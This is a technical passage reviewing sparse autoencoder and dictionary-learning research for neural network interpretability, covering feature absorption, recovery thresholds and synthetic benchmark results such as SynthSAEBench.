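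In the same example, if more than half the inputs contain a pair, the dictionary made of the three opposite directions has a lower loss than the one made of the true directions. With 80% pairs and the best scale for each dictionary, the error is 0.1 for the true directions and about 0.047 for their opposites. The first section showed this reversal for a learner that looks for the sparsest codes, but here it happens without a sparsity penalty.

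Cui and colleagues describe two errors, shrinking and vanishing, that occur in the codes when W = Φᵀ and features overlap. In their example of shrinking, two features with magnitudes 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions, and a third with magnitude 0.5 is perpendicular to both. The encoder returns 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the weakest feature appears strongest. In their example of vanishing, the three directions in the plane have magnitudes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

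The encoder causes only some of these errors. In the second example, subtracting 0.3 from all three magnitudes leaves the activation unchanged, so ℓ1 minimisation over nonnegative codes would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). Like the encoder, it loses the third feature, because the activation contains no evidence that this feature was active. The encoder then adds a further error by returning (0.3, 0, 0) instead of (0.4, 0.2, 0). In the first example, it adds no error, since ℓ1 minimisation returns the same code.

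As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error differently in each activation dimension. Dimensions that many features share get smaller weights, and in practice they set each weight from the dimension's variance. In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, this weighting reduced the error in the recovered codes when features were relatively dense, and left the reconstruction error about the same. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an automated interpretability score by an average of about 3.8 percentage points over twelve layers. That score measures how well a language model can use a short description of an atom to predict when the atom is active, so a higher score does not show that the atom is a true feature.

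The theory behind the weights compares the weighted loss with the error in the codes at W = Φᵀ, but does not prove that minimising the weighted loss gives better atoms. No weighting can reveal an error in the code that leaves the activation unchanged. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, such errors form a 180-dimensional space.

### Nested features

Features in real text are rarely independent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that the classical uniqueness theorems need the active features to occur in varied combinations, a condition that network activations do not meet. He poses an open problem: when does an SAE-style loss recover the true directions, and when does it merge features that occur together? *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports that the research agenda accompanying his survey solves the case of two nested features, where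 the optimal dictionary has one atom on the parent and the other on the joint direction.

A simple example shows why. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be orthogonal directions for "animal" and "dog", and suppose "dog" is never active without "animal". Each feature has magnitude 1 when active, so every nonzero activation is either φ₁ or φ₁ + φ₂. The dictionary has two unit-length atoms, and the loss for each input is half the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the code's values.

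| Activation | Sum with true atoms | Sum with parent and joint atoms |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 1 | 1 |
| φ₁ + φ₂ | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries can reproduce the activations exactly, but the second does so with a smaller sum of code values. No other dictionary does better, because with unit-length atoms the sum is always at least the length of the reconstruction. The two are equal when a single atom points along the activation, and the second dictionary has such an atom for each of the two possible activations. This holds for every λ and however rare dogs are, as long as some occur.

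The agenda's result concerns exact coding, in which a solver finds the best code for each input. An ordinary SAE has a more limited encoder, but in this small case it can reach the same minimum, so the true dictionary is not optimal for it either. Ignoring the shrinkage due to λ, which rescaling corrects, a unit with encoder weights φ₁ − φ₂ outputs 1 for an animal that is not a dog and 0 for a dog. A unit with encoder weights √2 φ₂ outputs 0 and √2, respectively. Interpretability researchers call this pattern feature absorption because the "animal" unit no longer responds to dogs.

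Letting the magnitudes vary doesn't restore the true atoms. Suppose both magnitudes lie between 1 and 2. An atom in the direction φ₁ + 2φ₂, together with φ₁, can reproduce every joint activation aφ₁ + bφ₂ with nonnegative coefficients. These coefficients sum to about a + 0.62b, compared with a + b for the true dictionary. A wider dictionary doesn't help either as long as "dog" never occurs by itself, because the extra atoms can lower the loss further by matching other mixtures of the two features.

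The result is less severe if the second feature is sometimes active alone. A nonnegative code cannot reproduce φ₂ from the parent and joint atoms, so merging now causes reconstruction error. For small λ, the best atom for the second feature tilts towards the parent by roughly λ times the ratio of joint to solo inputs, in radians. With λ = 0.01 and 20 joint inputs per solo input, the tilt is about 11°, and the atom's cosine with the true direction is 0.98. The merged optimum therefore requires strict or very nearly strict nesting, unless the penalty is large.

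With enough variety in the data, a wrong dictionary also becomes less efficient. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers data containing every combination of features, and dictionaries that reproduce all of that data. Suppose neither a dictionary's size nor its maximum number of active atoms can be reduced without increasing the other. Then it either is the true dictionary or needs at least twice as many atoms as the true one for some input. Nested features lack this variety. Even with that variety, the result concerns the worst input, whereas an SAE's loss is an average, so training may still produce a dictionary that encodes an uncommon combination inefficiently.

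### Merging and splitting without nesting

Independent features can also merge or split. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, derives both effects from the population objective, which is the loss averaged over the whole input distribution, so finite data and poor training can't be the only causes. It scores a direction by how much of the still unexplained activation projects onto it above the sparsity threshold.

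An SAE with fewer atoms than there are true features has to compromise, and it can merge features as a result. Suppose there are two orthogonal features, each active independently with probability p and magnitude 1, and the SAE has only one atom, v. The atom reduces the loss by ½(v·y − λ)² on every input y where v·y is above the sparsity penalty λ. With λ = 0.3, pointing the atom along one of the true features gives a lower average loss than pointing it midway between them when p is below about 17%. Above that, the midway direction is better because it reduces the loss much more on inputs that contain both features. If λ is close to zero, the midway direction is better at almost any p.

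Extra atoms create the opposite problem. If the same two features have three atoms, placing the third on the joint direction gives a lower loss than leaving it unused, because it reduces the sum for joint inputs from 2 to 1.41. Each feature is then represented by its own atom when it is active alone and by the shared atom when both are active. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, only one input in 10,000 benefits, but an unused atom would benefit none. Researchers can't choose M to avoid both problems because nobody knows m for a real network.

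The workshop paper also finds that an SAE can recover a feature's direction without recovering the inputs on which the feature is active, and vice versa. In the nested example, the "animal" atom has exactly the right direction, but its unit is inactive on dogs. The unit for the joint atom is active on exactly the right inputs, but its atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction. An SAE could therefore score well on directions and badly on codes, or the reverse.

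According to the paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide under special conditions, such as when single-feature inputs dominate. This is close to the case where Cui and colleagues prove full recovery. The paper attributes absorption to the order in which atoms form, because each atom changes what is left for the next to explain. But in the nested example, the absorbed dictionary is the global minimum, so learning the atoms in a different order would not remove absorption.

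### A transition that depends on the values

Exact ℓ1 minimisation with a known dictionary has the same threshold however the magnitudes of the nonzero coefficients are distributed. This need not be true of training an autoencoder. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that compresses a sparse vector x into fewer hidden units, each of which outputs only the sign of a weighted sum of x's entries. A linear decoder then reconstructs x.

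Let r be the number of hidden units divided by the number of entries in x, and let q be the probability that an entry is nonzero. In the experiments, training ended in one of two solutions. One mixes all the entries by a random rotation, just as it would for data with no sparsity. The other gives each hidden unit a single entry of x and ignores the remaining entries. If the entries have variance 1, the average squared errors are

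rotation: 1 − (2/π) r

one entry per unit: 1 − r (mean of |x₁|)²

The second solution is therefore better when the mean absolute value of an entry is above √(2/π), or about 0.80. If the nonzero values are ±1, rescaled to give variance 1, the mean absolute value is √q, so the transition happens at q = 2/π, when about 64% of the entries are nonzero. If the nonzero values are Gaussian, the mean absolute value is √q × 0.80, which is below the threshold for every q less than 1, so there is no transition.

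Kögler and colleagues prove the Gaussian case more fully. In the limit of large vectors, gradient descent on sparse Gaussian data follows the same path as on dense Gaussian data and ends with the same error. For other distributions, they prove which of the two solutions has the lower error, but their evidence that training finds one of them is experimental. Adding a nonlinear function after the decoder provably reduces the error on sparse Gaussian data, so the linear decoder was partly why the network could not use the sparsity.

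These results do not carry over directly to an SAE used for interpretability. The compression network receives the sparse vector, whereas an SAE receives a dense mixture of features and has to separate them. The compression network also has fewer hidden units than inputs, all active on every input, while an SAE usually has many more atoms than dimensions and keeps most of them at zero. In these respects, the compression network resembles a network that puts features into superposition more than one that extracts them. The direction of the transition also differs from compressed sensing, because the solution that isolates individual entries is better when the data are denser.

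## Controlled sweeps of sparsity, dimension and penalty

Barin-Pacela and colleagues come closest to running the test proposed at the end of the first section, which checks whether a learner without the dictionary fails at the same point as ℓ1 minimisation with it. Other experiments vary the number of active features, the size of the dictionary or the sparsity penalty. ℓ1 minimisation could easily solve most of the problems in these experiments if it had the true dictionary, but SAEs still fail in many of them.

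### Varying the number of dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generate their data from a random Gaussian dictionary. For each input they choose k of the m features, draw each one's magnitude uniformly between 0 and 1, and sum the scaled atoms without adding noise. They withhold some combinations of features from training. Feature 1 occurs there only with features from the first half of the list, and a separate test set pairs it with features from the second half. The MCC scores below compare codes, not directions, and are for inputs like those in training except where withheld combinations are mentioned.

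The sweep covered dictionaries of 50, 100 and 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 active. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, its MCC rose abruptly to nearly 1 as the number of dimensions increased. The rise was steeper for larger dictionaries, as the theory predicts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues locate the transition near n = 2k ln(m/k), the usual rule of thumb with C = 2.

Across the nine combinations in the sweep, the rule requires roughly 25% to 50% more dimensions than the signed Donoho–Tanner curve. This doesn't contradict the curve, which marks 50% success rather than a near-perfect score. With at most 200 features the transition is wide, and FISTA's sparsity penalty removes weak features, which are common when magnitudes go down to zero.

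The same sweep included DL-FISTA, a classical dictionary learning method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the atoms. Its MCC followed the same curve as FISTA with the true dictionary, but shifted towards higher δ. The known-dictionary threshold therefore predicts the shape of DL-FISTA's transition and, apart from the shift, its position. SAEs also improved somewhat with more dimensions, but their MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5 and stayed there even when the other methods were nearly perfect, so it is a poor indicator of which side of the threshold the problem is on.

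### Varying the number of active features

In a second sweep, with 1,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues raised k and increased n according to the rule, so that the problem stayed solvable with a known dictionary. They used each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 had a magnitude above 0.5 on withheld combinations. FISTA with the true dictionary did well throughout. DL-FISTA beat a supervised linear probe on the activations up to about 10 active features. At higher k, its performance collapsed because it no longer learned the right dictionary. Dictionary learning can therefore fail as k rises, even when n rises enough to keep the codes recoverable given the true dictionary.

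In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) found a similar divergence in a much smaller problem. They trained a network to classify inputs whose labels depended on 16 sparse features, but only through 8 linear measurements of them. The network's 8-dimensional activations were an invertible linear function of those measurements, so they contained the features in superposition. One, two or three features were active at a time, with exponentially distributed magnitudes.

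With the matrix known, nonnegative ℓ1 inference recovered the codes almost perfectly for one, two and three active features. Standard dictionary learning software, given only the activations, reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active feature and did notably worse with two and three. These three sparsity levels correspond to ρ = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, all below the nonnegative threshold of 0.558 at δ = 0.5.

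The result for one active feature is more surprising, because every activation then points exactly along a true atom, and sorting the activations by direction would reveal the dictionary. A learner that found 14 of the 16 features perfectly and missed the other two would have an MCC of 0.86. Since the data were enough to identify the dictionary, the algorithm must have got stuck. With three active features there may be a second reason. If the software's codes could take either sign, the relevant threshold is the signed one, which for this problem is about 7.9 dimensions, almost exactly the 8 available. The ℓ1 method that used the true matrix had the advantage of a known sign.

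Zhou and Klindt present their results as an explanation of why SAEs succeed, but they did not train an SAE in this experiment.

### Adding features and samples

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also raised the number of features from 50 to 10,000 with 10 active at once and 5,000 training samples. They combined different dictionaries with different ways of inferring the code:

| Dictionary | Inference | MCC |
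|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 at every size |
| From DL-FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 at smaller sizes, 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| From an SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| From an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |

On withheld combinations, FISTA with the true dictionary still had an MCC of at least 0.83. With 5,000 features, the atoms DL-FISTA learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and SAE atoms did about as badly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem.

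But the experiment probably used too little data to test this. With 5,000 or 10,000 features, the counting minimum of m/(1 − ρ) samples is more than the 5,000 used. At the largest size, each feature was active in only about five samples. The physicists' stricter estimate, for a learner that starts with no information, is m²/n samples, which is under 5,000 with 500 features but over that with 5,000 features. With so few samples, we would expect DL-FISTA to fail at the largest sizes, as it did, whatever the sparsity.

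A separate sweep over sample size, with 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, supports this reading. The counting minimum is 127 samples. DL-FISTA had an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 samples and about 0.98 with 1,000, after which it stopped improving. More data barely helped the SAEs, which suggests their problem was different. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the sample size grew.

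Dictionary learning can succeed at much larger sizes when there is enough data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, generated a million 768-dimensional activations, with 60 active features on average, from dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features. In some settings all features were equally common, while in others a few were very common and most were rare. Their method, ConSDL, infers every code with FISTA during training, as DL-FISTA does. ConSDL recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Even with 12,288 equally common features, each was active in nearly 5,000 samples.

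Judged by the average number of active features, all 16 settings are comfortably below the known-dictionary threshold. For the largest dictionary, ℓ1 minimisation with nonnegative codes would need about 370 dimensions. ConSDL's success is therefore compatible with the threshold but does not show where the method would fail. ConSDL also adds two steps to per-sample inference. After FISTA has chosen the active atoms, it re-estimates their values without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage. It also penalises atoms that are active together and point in very similar directions. These steps could explain some of its advantage over DL-FISTA.

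### Encoder or dictionary

An SAE can return the wrong codes because its atoms are wrong or because its encoder computes poor codes from good atoms. O'Neill and Klindt emphasise the encoder, in line with their theorem that a single pass cannot be exact. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck. Much of the disagreement goes away once we look at what each group's experiments can separate.

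O'Neill and Klindt worked mainly with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 active at a time, with Gaussian values. They first trained encoders directly on the true codes, without a dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the ordinary SAE encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. In another experiment, they fixed the decoder to the true dictionary and trained only the encoder. Encoders with a hidden layer again did better than the ordinary one, by nearly 10%, and optimising each code separately did best. The ordinary encoder therefore loses information even under ideal conditions, but these experiments don't measure how much this matters when the dictionary is also wrong.

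O'Neill and Klindt also trained every method on 1,024 samples without giving it the codes or the dictionary. Sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the codes and by about 10% on the atoms' directions. But optimising codes on the SAE's own dictionary gave about the same MCC as the SAE encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later made the same comparison and got the same result.

The sizes of these gaps are hard to interpret. The main experiments are almost exactly at the signed threshold, so even ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary would often fail. The Gaussian values also take both signs. If the SAE's units are ReLUs, even a unit that perfectly reproduced the positive half of its feature would correlate with it at only about 0.73. Sparse coding can represent both signs, so some of its lead may come from this difference. However, standard dictionary learning software did considerably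 better than O'Neill and Klindt's own sparse coding implementation, so their comparison may understate what per-sample inference can do.

They then varied m and n, with 3 or 9 active features. Sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere, and its lead was largest where the k·ln(m/k) rule predicts that the codes are recoverable. This is expected because every method loses information beyond the threshold, so better inference helps less there. The threshold therefore helps predict how much an SAE leaves unrecovered, but not where the SAE itself starts to fail. When some features were much more common and stronger than others, the MCC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 and sparse coding's lead shrank.

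Better recovery on synthetic data did not lead to more interpretable features on the language model GPT-2. O'Neill and Klindt scored the GPT-2 features automatically for interpretability, using a method like the one in the previous section, which does not show whether a feature is true. Features from an encoder with a hidden layer had a median score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. O'Neill and Klindt suspect that they trained the sparse coding poorly.

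Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the learned dictionary is the bottleneck, based on the last two rows of the table above, where replacing the encoder with FISTA hardly changed the MCC. With 5,000 features, retuning the penalty raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, far below the 0.95 achievable with the true dictionary. Correcting the atoms' lengths made no difference, so the error was in their directions. But they also call the encoder the bottleneck based on their sweep over δ, and their results for small dictionaries are more mixed than their main conclusion suggests.

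With 100 features and plentiful data, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs still activated about 90 units per input when only 10 features were active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained them with a sparsity weight of 0.0001 and varied the penalty only at inference, after training. A stronger penalty in training might have produced better atoms. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active units directly, came close to the right dictionary at this size, with an average cosine of 0.93 for their atoms and an MCC of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. That MCC is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 to 0.45 that the same paper reports for TopK in its sweep over sample size. DL-FISTA reached 0.94 within five rounds when it started from the TopK dictionary, but needed about 50 when it started from random atoms.

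Choi and colleagues' experiments include both good and bad dictionaries, which makes the pattern clearer. They trained SAEs on the synthetic data described above, with equally common features, then kept the learned atoms and recomputed the codes with FISTA. The cosines are averages over learned atoms matched one-to-one with the true atoms.

| SAE | Features | Cosine of atoms | MCC, SAE encoder | MCC, FISTA |
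|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| TopK | 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the atoms are nearly right, the encoder causes most of the remaining error and FISTA removes most of it, but changing the encoder barely helps when the atoms are wrong. Both groups could therefore be right about their own experiments, since O'Neill and Klindt mostly tested encoders under conditions that removed the dictionary problem.

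The table also shows that the known-dictionary threshold predicts the SAEs' failure poorly. The number of active features per dimension, ρ, is about 0.08 in every row. The threshold falls from about 0.37 with 3,072 features to about 0.20 with 12,288, so ρ stays well within the recoverable range. Yet the TopK SAE learns an almost perfect dictionary with 3,072 features and a nearly useless one with 12,288.

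Swapping the encoder after training cannot show why a dictionary is bad. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the learner updates its atoms using the inferred codes, so errors in the codes can spoil the dictionary. For the three directions in the plane and the code (1, 0.4, 0), projecting and clipping keeps only the first feature. The update then pulls the first atom towards the whole activation, φ₁ + 0.4φ₂, which lies 23° away from φ₁. Exact inference would return the true code and leave the atoms where they are. The pulls on the first atom cancel if the second and third features are equally often the first feature's weaker partner, but not if some features occur together more often than others.

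On this account, the encoder could have caused the bad dictionary, even though replacing it afterwards doesn't help. The better test is to train one learner with an encoder and another with per-sample inference on the same data. The comparisons of SAEs with DL-FISTA and ConSDL do roughly this, and per-sample inference does better in both when there is enough data. They are not perfectly controlled, because the methods also differ in how they update the atoms and how strongly they penalise dense codes. Vafaii and colleagues report a similar result for their own encoder-free method, whose lead over SAEs on synthetic data grew as superposition increased. They don't attribute the whole improvement to inference, because they also changed how the atoms are updated to address the fact that ordinary gradient updates learn rarer features more slowly.

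A larger encoder may not be enough. In the problem with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE. It then recovered the codes almost perfectly for the pairs of features it had seen in training, but it encoded the withheld pair entirely in terms of those familiar pairs. Given the right dictionary, FISTA does not depend on which combinations appeared in training.

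### Varying the penalty

The largest set of negative results comes from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The paper follows a protocol from Levine's research agenda for testing when an SAE recovers true features and when it merges nested ones. The data have 256 features in 64 random dimensions. Each feature is active with probability 1/32, so about eight are active at once, with magnitudes between 1 and 2. The protocol varies the sparsity penalty λ, the number of learned atoms M, and the share of feature pairs in which one feature never occurs without the other.

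Without nesting, ρ is 0.125, while the nonnegative threshold at δ = 0.25 is about 0.37. With the true dictionary, ℓ1 minimisation would need about 31 of the 64 dimensions, and only about 50 even for an input with 16 active features. There were 262,144 training samples, so each feature was active about 8,000 times. Neither the threshold nor the amount of data gives us a reason to expect failure.

None of the 200 SAEs trained with the full protocol recovered the dictionary. A dictionary counts as recovered only if every true feature has its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. In 156 of the 200 runs, no feature met this standard. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the activations' squared length. The table shows the results for M = 256 with half of the pairs nested.

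| Penalty λ | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of 0.90 or more | Active units relative to true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 of 256 | 13 times |
| 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 of 256 | 12 times |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 of 256 | 13 times |
| 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 of 256 | 19 times |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 of 256 | 20 times |

A dictionary of 256 random atoms would give a median best cosine of about 0.35, so the SAEs had learned something about the true directions, but not enough to identify most of them. At λ = 0.001, doubling M to 512 helped most, raising the median cosine from 0.57 to 0.71 and the share of features that met the 0.95 standard from 0.1% to 3.6%. Nesting had little effect. Even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, no SAE merged two features by the protocol's definition, although merging is optimal for two nested features under exact inference (see the section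 on SAE theory).

The paper calls the outcome a diffuse phase and tests two simple explanations for it. Training the best M = 256 setting for twice as long raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Replacing the protocol's full-batch updates with minibatches gave a similar median, 0.739, in a small fraction of the time, which made it possible to train 20 SAEs at each of the grid's 165 settings. None of these 3,300 SAEs recovered the dictionary either, and the best setting matched only 4.6% of the features on average.

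A rough calculation suggests that the SAE's loss itself favours dense codes here. An SAE can assign two units to each of 64 directions at right angles to each other, one for the positive part of the activation along that direction and one for the negative part. These 128 units reproduce every activation exactly in a single pass, whatever the true features are. With eight active features, the units' values sum to about 28 on average, compared with 12 for the true code, so the loss would favour the true dictionary if inference were exact.

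A one-pass encoder, however, cannot compute the true code. With the true atoms, interference from the other active features gives each estimate an error of about 0.5, so a sparse code leaves a reconstruction loss of around 1. The dense code has a loss of only 28λ, or 0.28 at the largest penalty in the grid. By this estimate, λ would have to be about six times larger for the sparse code to have the lower loss. The trained SAEs may not have found exactly this solution, but at λ = 0.01 their units were active on nearly half of all inputs, as such pairs of units would be.

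The same calculation may help explain why the first test in 2022 succeeded. With 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five weaker features active at once, interference is much smaller, so the sparse code reaches a lower loss at a λ of only about 0.001. If this is right, the encoder is partly responsible for the diffuse phase, because its errors raise the loss of the true dictionary.

Some of the numbers in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* make the evidence look more extensive than it is. In 1,100 of the 3,300 minibatch runs, the SAE had only 128 atoms (M = 128), too few to recover 256 features. Nesting also makes one feature in each pair much rarer, so when all pairs are nested, the average number of active features falls from eight to about four. Only the runs without nesting have independent features and ρ = 0.125. Excluding those with M = 128, there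 are 200 such minibatch runs and 20 with the full protocol, all of which failed.

All of the runs use a single random dictionary and the plain ReLU SAE with an ℓ1 penalty. The 0.95 standard for every feature is strict, but the median cosines show that a somewhat looser one would not have changed the result. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, which gives the same δ of 0.25 and a ρ of 0.08. Their plain ReLU SAE learned those features with an average cosine of 0.98, and about 67 of its units were active for every 60 true features that were active. The lower ρ makes their problem somewhat easier, and it also has twelve times as many dimensions. But the most visible difference is that their SAE's codes had about the right sparsity, which no penalty in the diffuse-phase grid achieved in the full-protocol runs. Training a TopK SAE on the 256-feature data, or using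 much larger penalties, would show whether sparsity is what those runs lacked.

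## Synthetic benchmarks placed on the threshold curve

The sweeps in the previous section mostly used simple data. In 2026, two groups published harder synthetic tests. One has 32 features per dimension, and the other makes features occur together somewhat as concepts do in text. Neither group compared its test with the known-dictionary threshold, but both give n, m and the average number of active features, which is enough to work out where the tests lie relative to the threshold.

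### Thirty-two features per dimension

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and activated an average of 20 at a time. They chose 32 directions per dimension because earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more atoms per dimension. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, so M and L0 both matched the true values.

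The test has two versions. In the "constant" version, every feature has the same probability of being active, 0.00625 (1 in 160). In the "variable" version, the probabilities range from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The magnitudes vary in both versions, following the same log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, as is usual, about two thirds of the magnitudes lie between 0.78 and 1.28.

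Korznikov and colleagues scored recovery by each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned atom. In the constant version, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. This figure is presumably the share of features with a similarity above 0.8, the only cut-off the paper gives.

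Random atoms would come close to the 67% explained variance here. Suppose we take 3,200 random directions and keep the 20 that project most strongly onto a given activation. Their cosines with the activation average about 0.28, and their sum, weighted by their projections and one common scale factor, explains about 63% of the variance. The same procedure with the true atoms explains about 69%. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that explained variance on this test barely differs between a perfect dictionary and a useless one.

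The TopK result is more surprising because the SAE learned the dictionary at a sparsity where ℓ1 minimisation would fail to recover typical codes, even given the true dictionary. At δ = 0.031, the threshold for nonnegative codes is ρ = 0.164, or about 16 active features in 100 dimensions. The test has 20 active features, for which ℓ1 minimisation would need about 117 dimensions.

This can happen because a learner can find the right directions without getting the codes right, as an earlier calculation showed. The TopK SAE's codes were probably poor. If its encoder weights were the true atoms, only about 7 of the 20 units it kept would belong to active features, because interference would push about 13 inactive features into the top 20. A trained encoder may do somewhat better. The number of active features also varies between inputs, and about 22% of inputs have 16 or fewer, so the SAE was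 trained on many examples on the easier side of the threshold.

The 0.8 cut-off is also lenient in so few dimensions. A typical feature here has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.35, and an atom midway between the two would pass the cut-off for both, with a cosine of about 0.82 to each. So the 99.9% doesn't quite prove that every feature has its own atom.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because it fixes the number of active units on every input, which limits the other solutions that training can reach. They did not test this explanation. The BatchTopK SAE fixes the number only on average. This should suit data in which k varies, but the BatchTopK SAE matched only 3 features.

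In the variable version, all four SAEs did worse than the best result in the constant version. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them very common features. Every SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If TopK found exactly the most common 43%, learning the rest would hardly have lowered its loss.

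### A benchmark with trees of features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with more structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. The feature directions are random, except that a short optimisation slightly reduces their overlap. The specified firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4.

Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, sixteen grandchildren and sixty-four great-grandchildren. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child. For example, "dog" and "bird" would exclude each other under "animal". The generator also adds weak random correlations between features. Each feature's magnitude when active averages between 4 and 5, typically with a standard deviation of about 0.6, and a child's magnitude rises and falls with its parent's.

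The benchmark has δ = 0.047 and ρ = 0.044. The threshold at that δ is ρ = 0.185, or about 142 active features. With the true dictionary, ℓ1 minimisation would need only about 250 of the 768 dimensions to recover the 34 active features. The trees and correlations do not change this threshold, because the generator chooses directions without regard to which features occur together, so one set of 34 features is about as easy to recover as another.

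Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Two problems with the same overlap can still differ in difficulty. With a billion features in 2,304 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.042, less than a quarter of the benchmark's, so such a model would lie almost exactly at the threshold if it had the benchmark's ρ of 0.044.

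The recommended SAE has 4,096 atoms, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the true dictionary. They compute the MCC from the atoms' directions and average it over the learned atoms, so an SAE could score 1 without representing the other 12,288 features. They also treat each unit as a detector for its best-matching feature and compute its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 combines precision, the share of the unit's activations on which the feature is active, with recall, the share of the feature's activations that the unit detects.

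No SAE came close to perfect. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. SAEs that use matching pursuit instead of an encoder had the best reconstructions but did poorly on both MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in between and close to each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs on language models show the same pattern, which is some evidence that the benchmark is realistic.

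They also trained supervised probes on the true labels to detect the 4,096 most common features, and these reached an average F1 of 0.974. A probe computes one weighted sum of the activation and applies a cut-off, much as a unit in an SAE encoder does. So a single pass can detect these features almost perfectly, and the SAEs' weaker scores come mainly from the weights they learned. The interference between features is also small enough for this to work. With 34 active features, it has a standard deviation of about 0.21 times a typical magnitude, so a typical active feature stands almost five standard deviations above it.

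### Changing the number of dimensions

Vafaii and colleagues used this generator to vary n from 256 to 1,536, with 4,096 atoms throughout. They compared SAEs with their own learner, BeFOND, which has no encoder. BeFOND treats each feature as either on or off and estimates the probability that it is on. It updates these probabilities repeatedly, and an atom that is probably on lowers the probabilities of atoms that overlap with it. The table gives the average MCC over three runs. The last two rows, which are not from the paper, give ρ for 34 active features and the threshold calculated from the formula for known dictionaries.

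| Dimensions | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BatchTopK | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Matryoshka | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| JumpReLU | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BeFOND | above 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
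| ρ | 0.133 | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| Threshold | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.185 | 0.203 | 0.235 |

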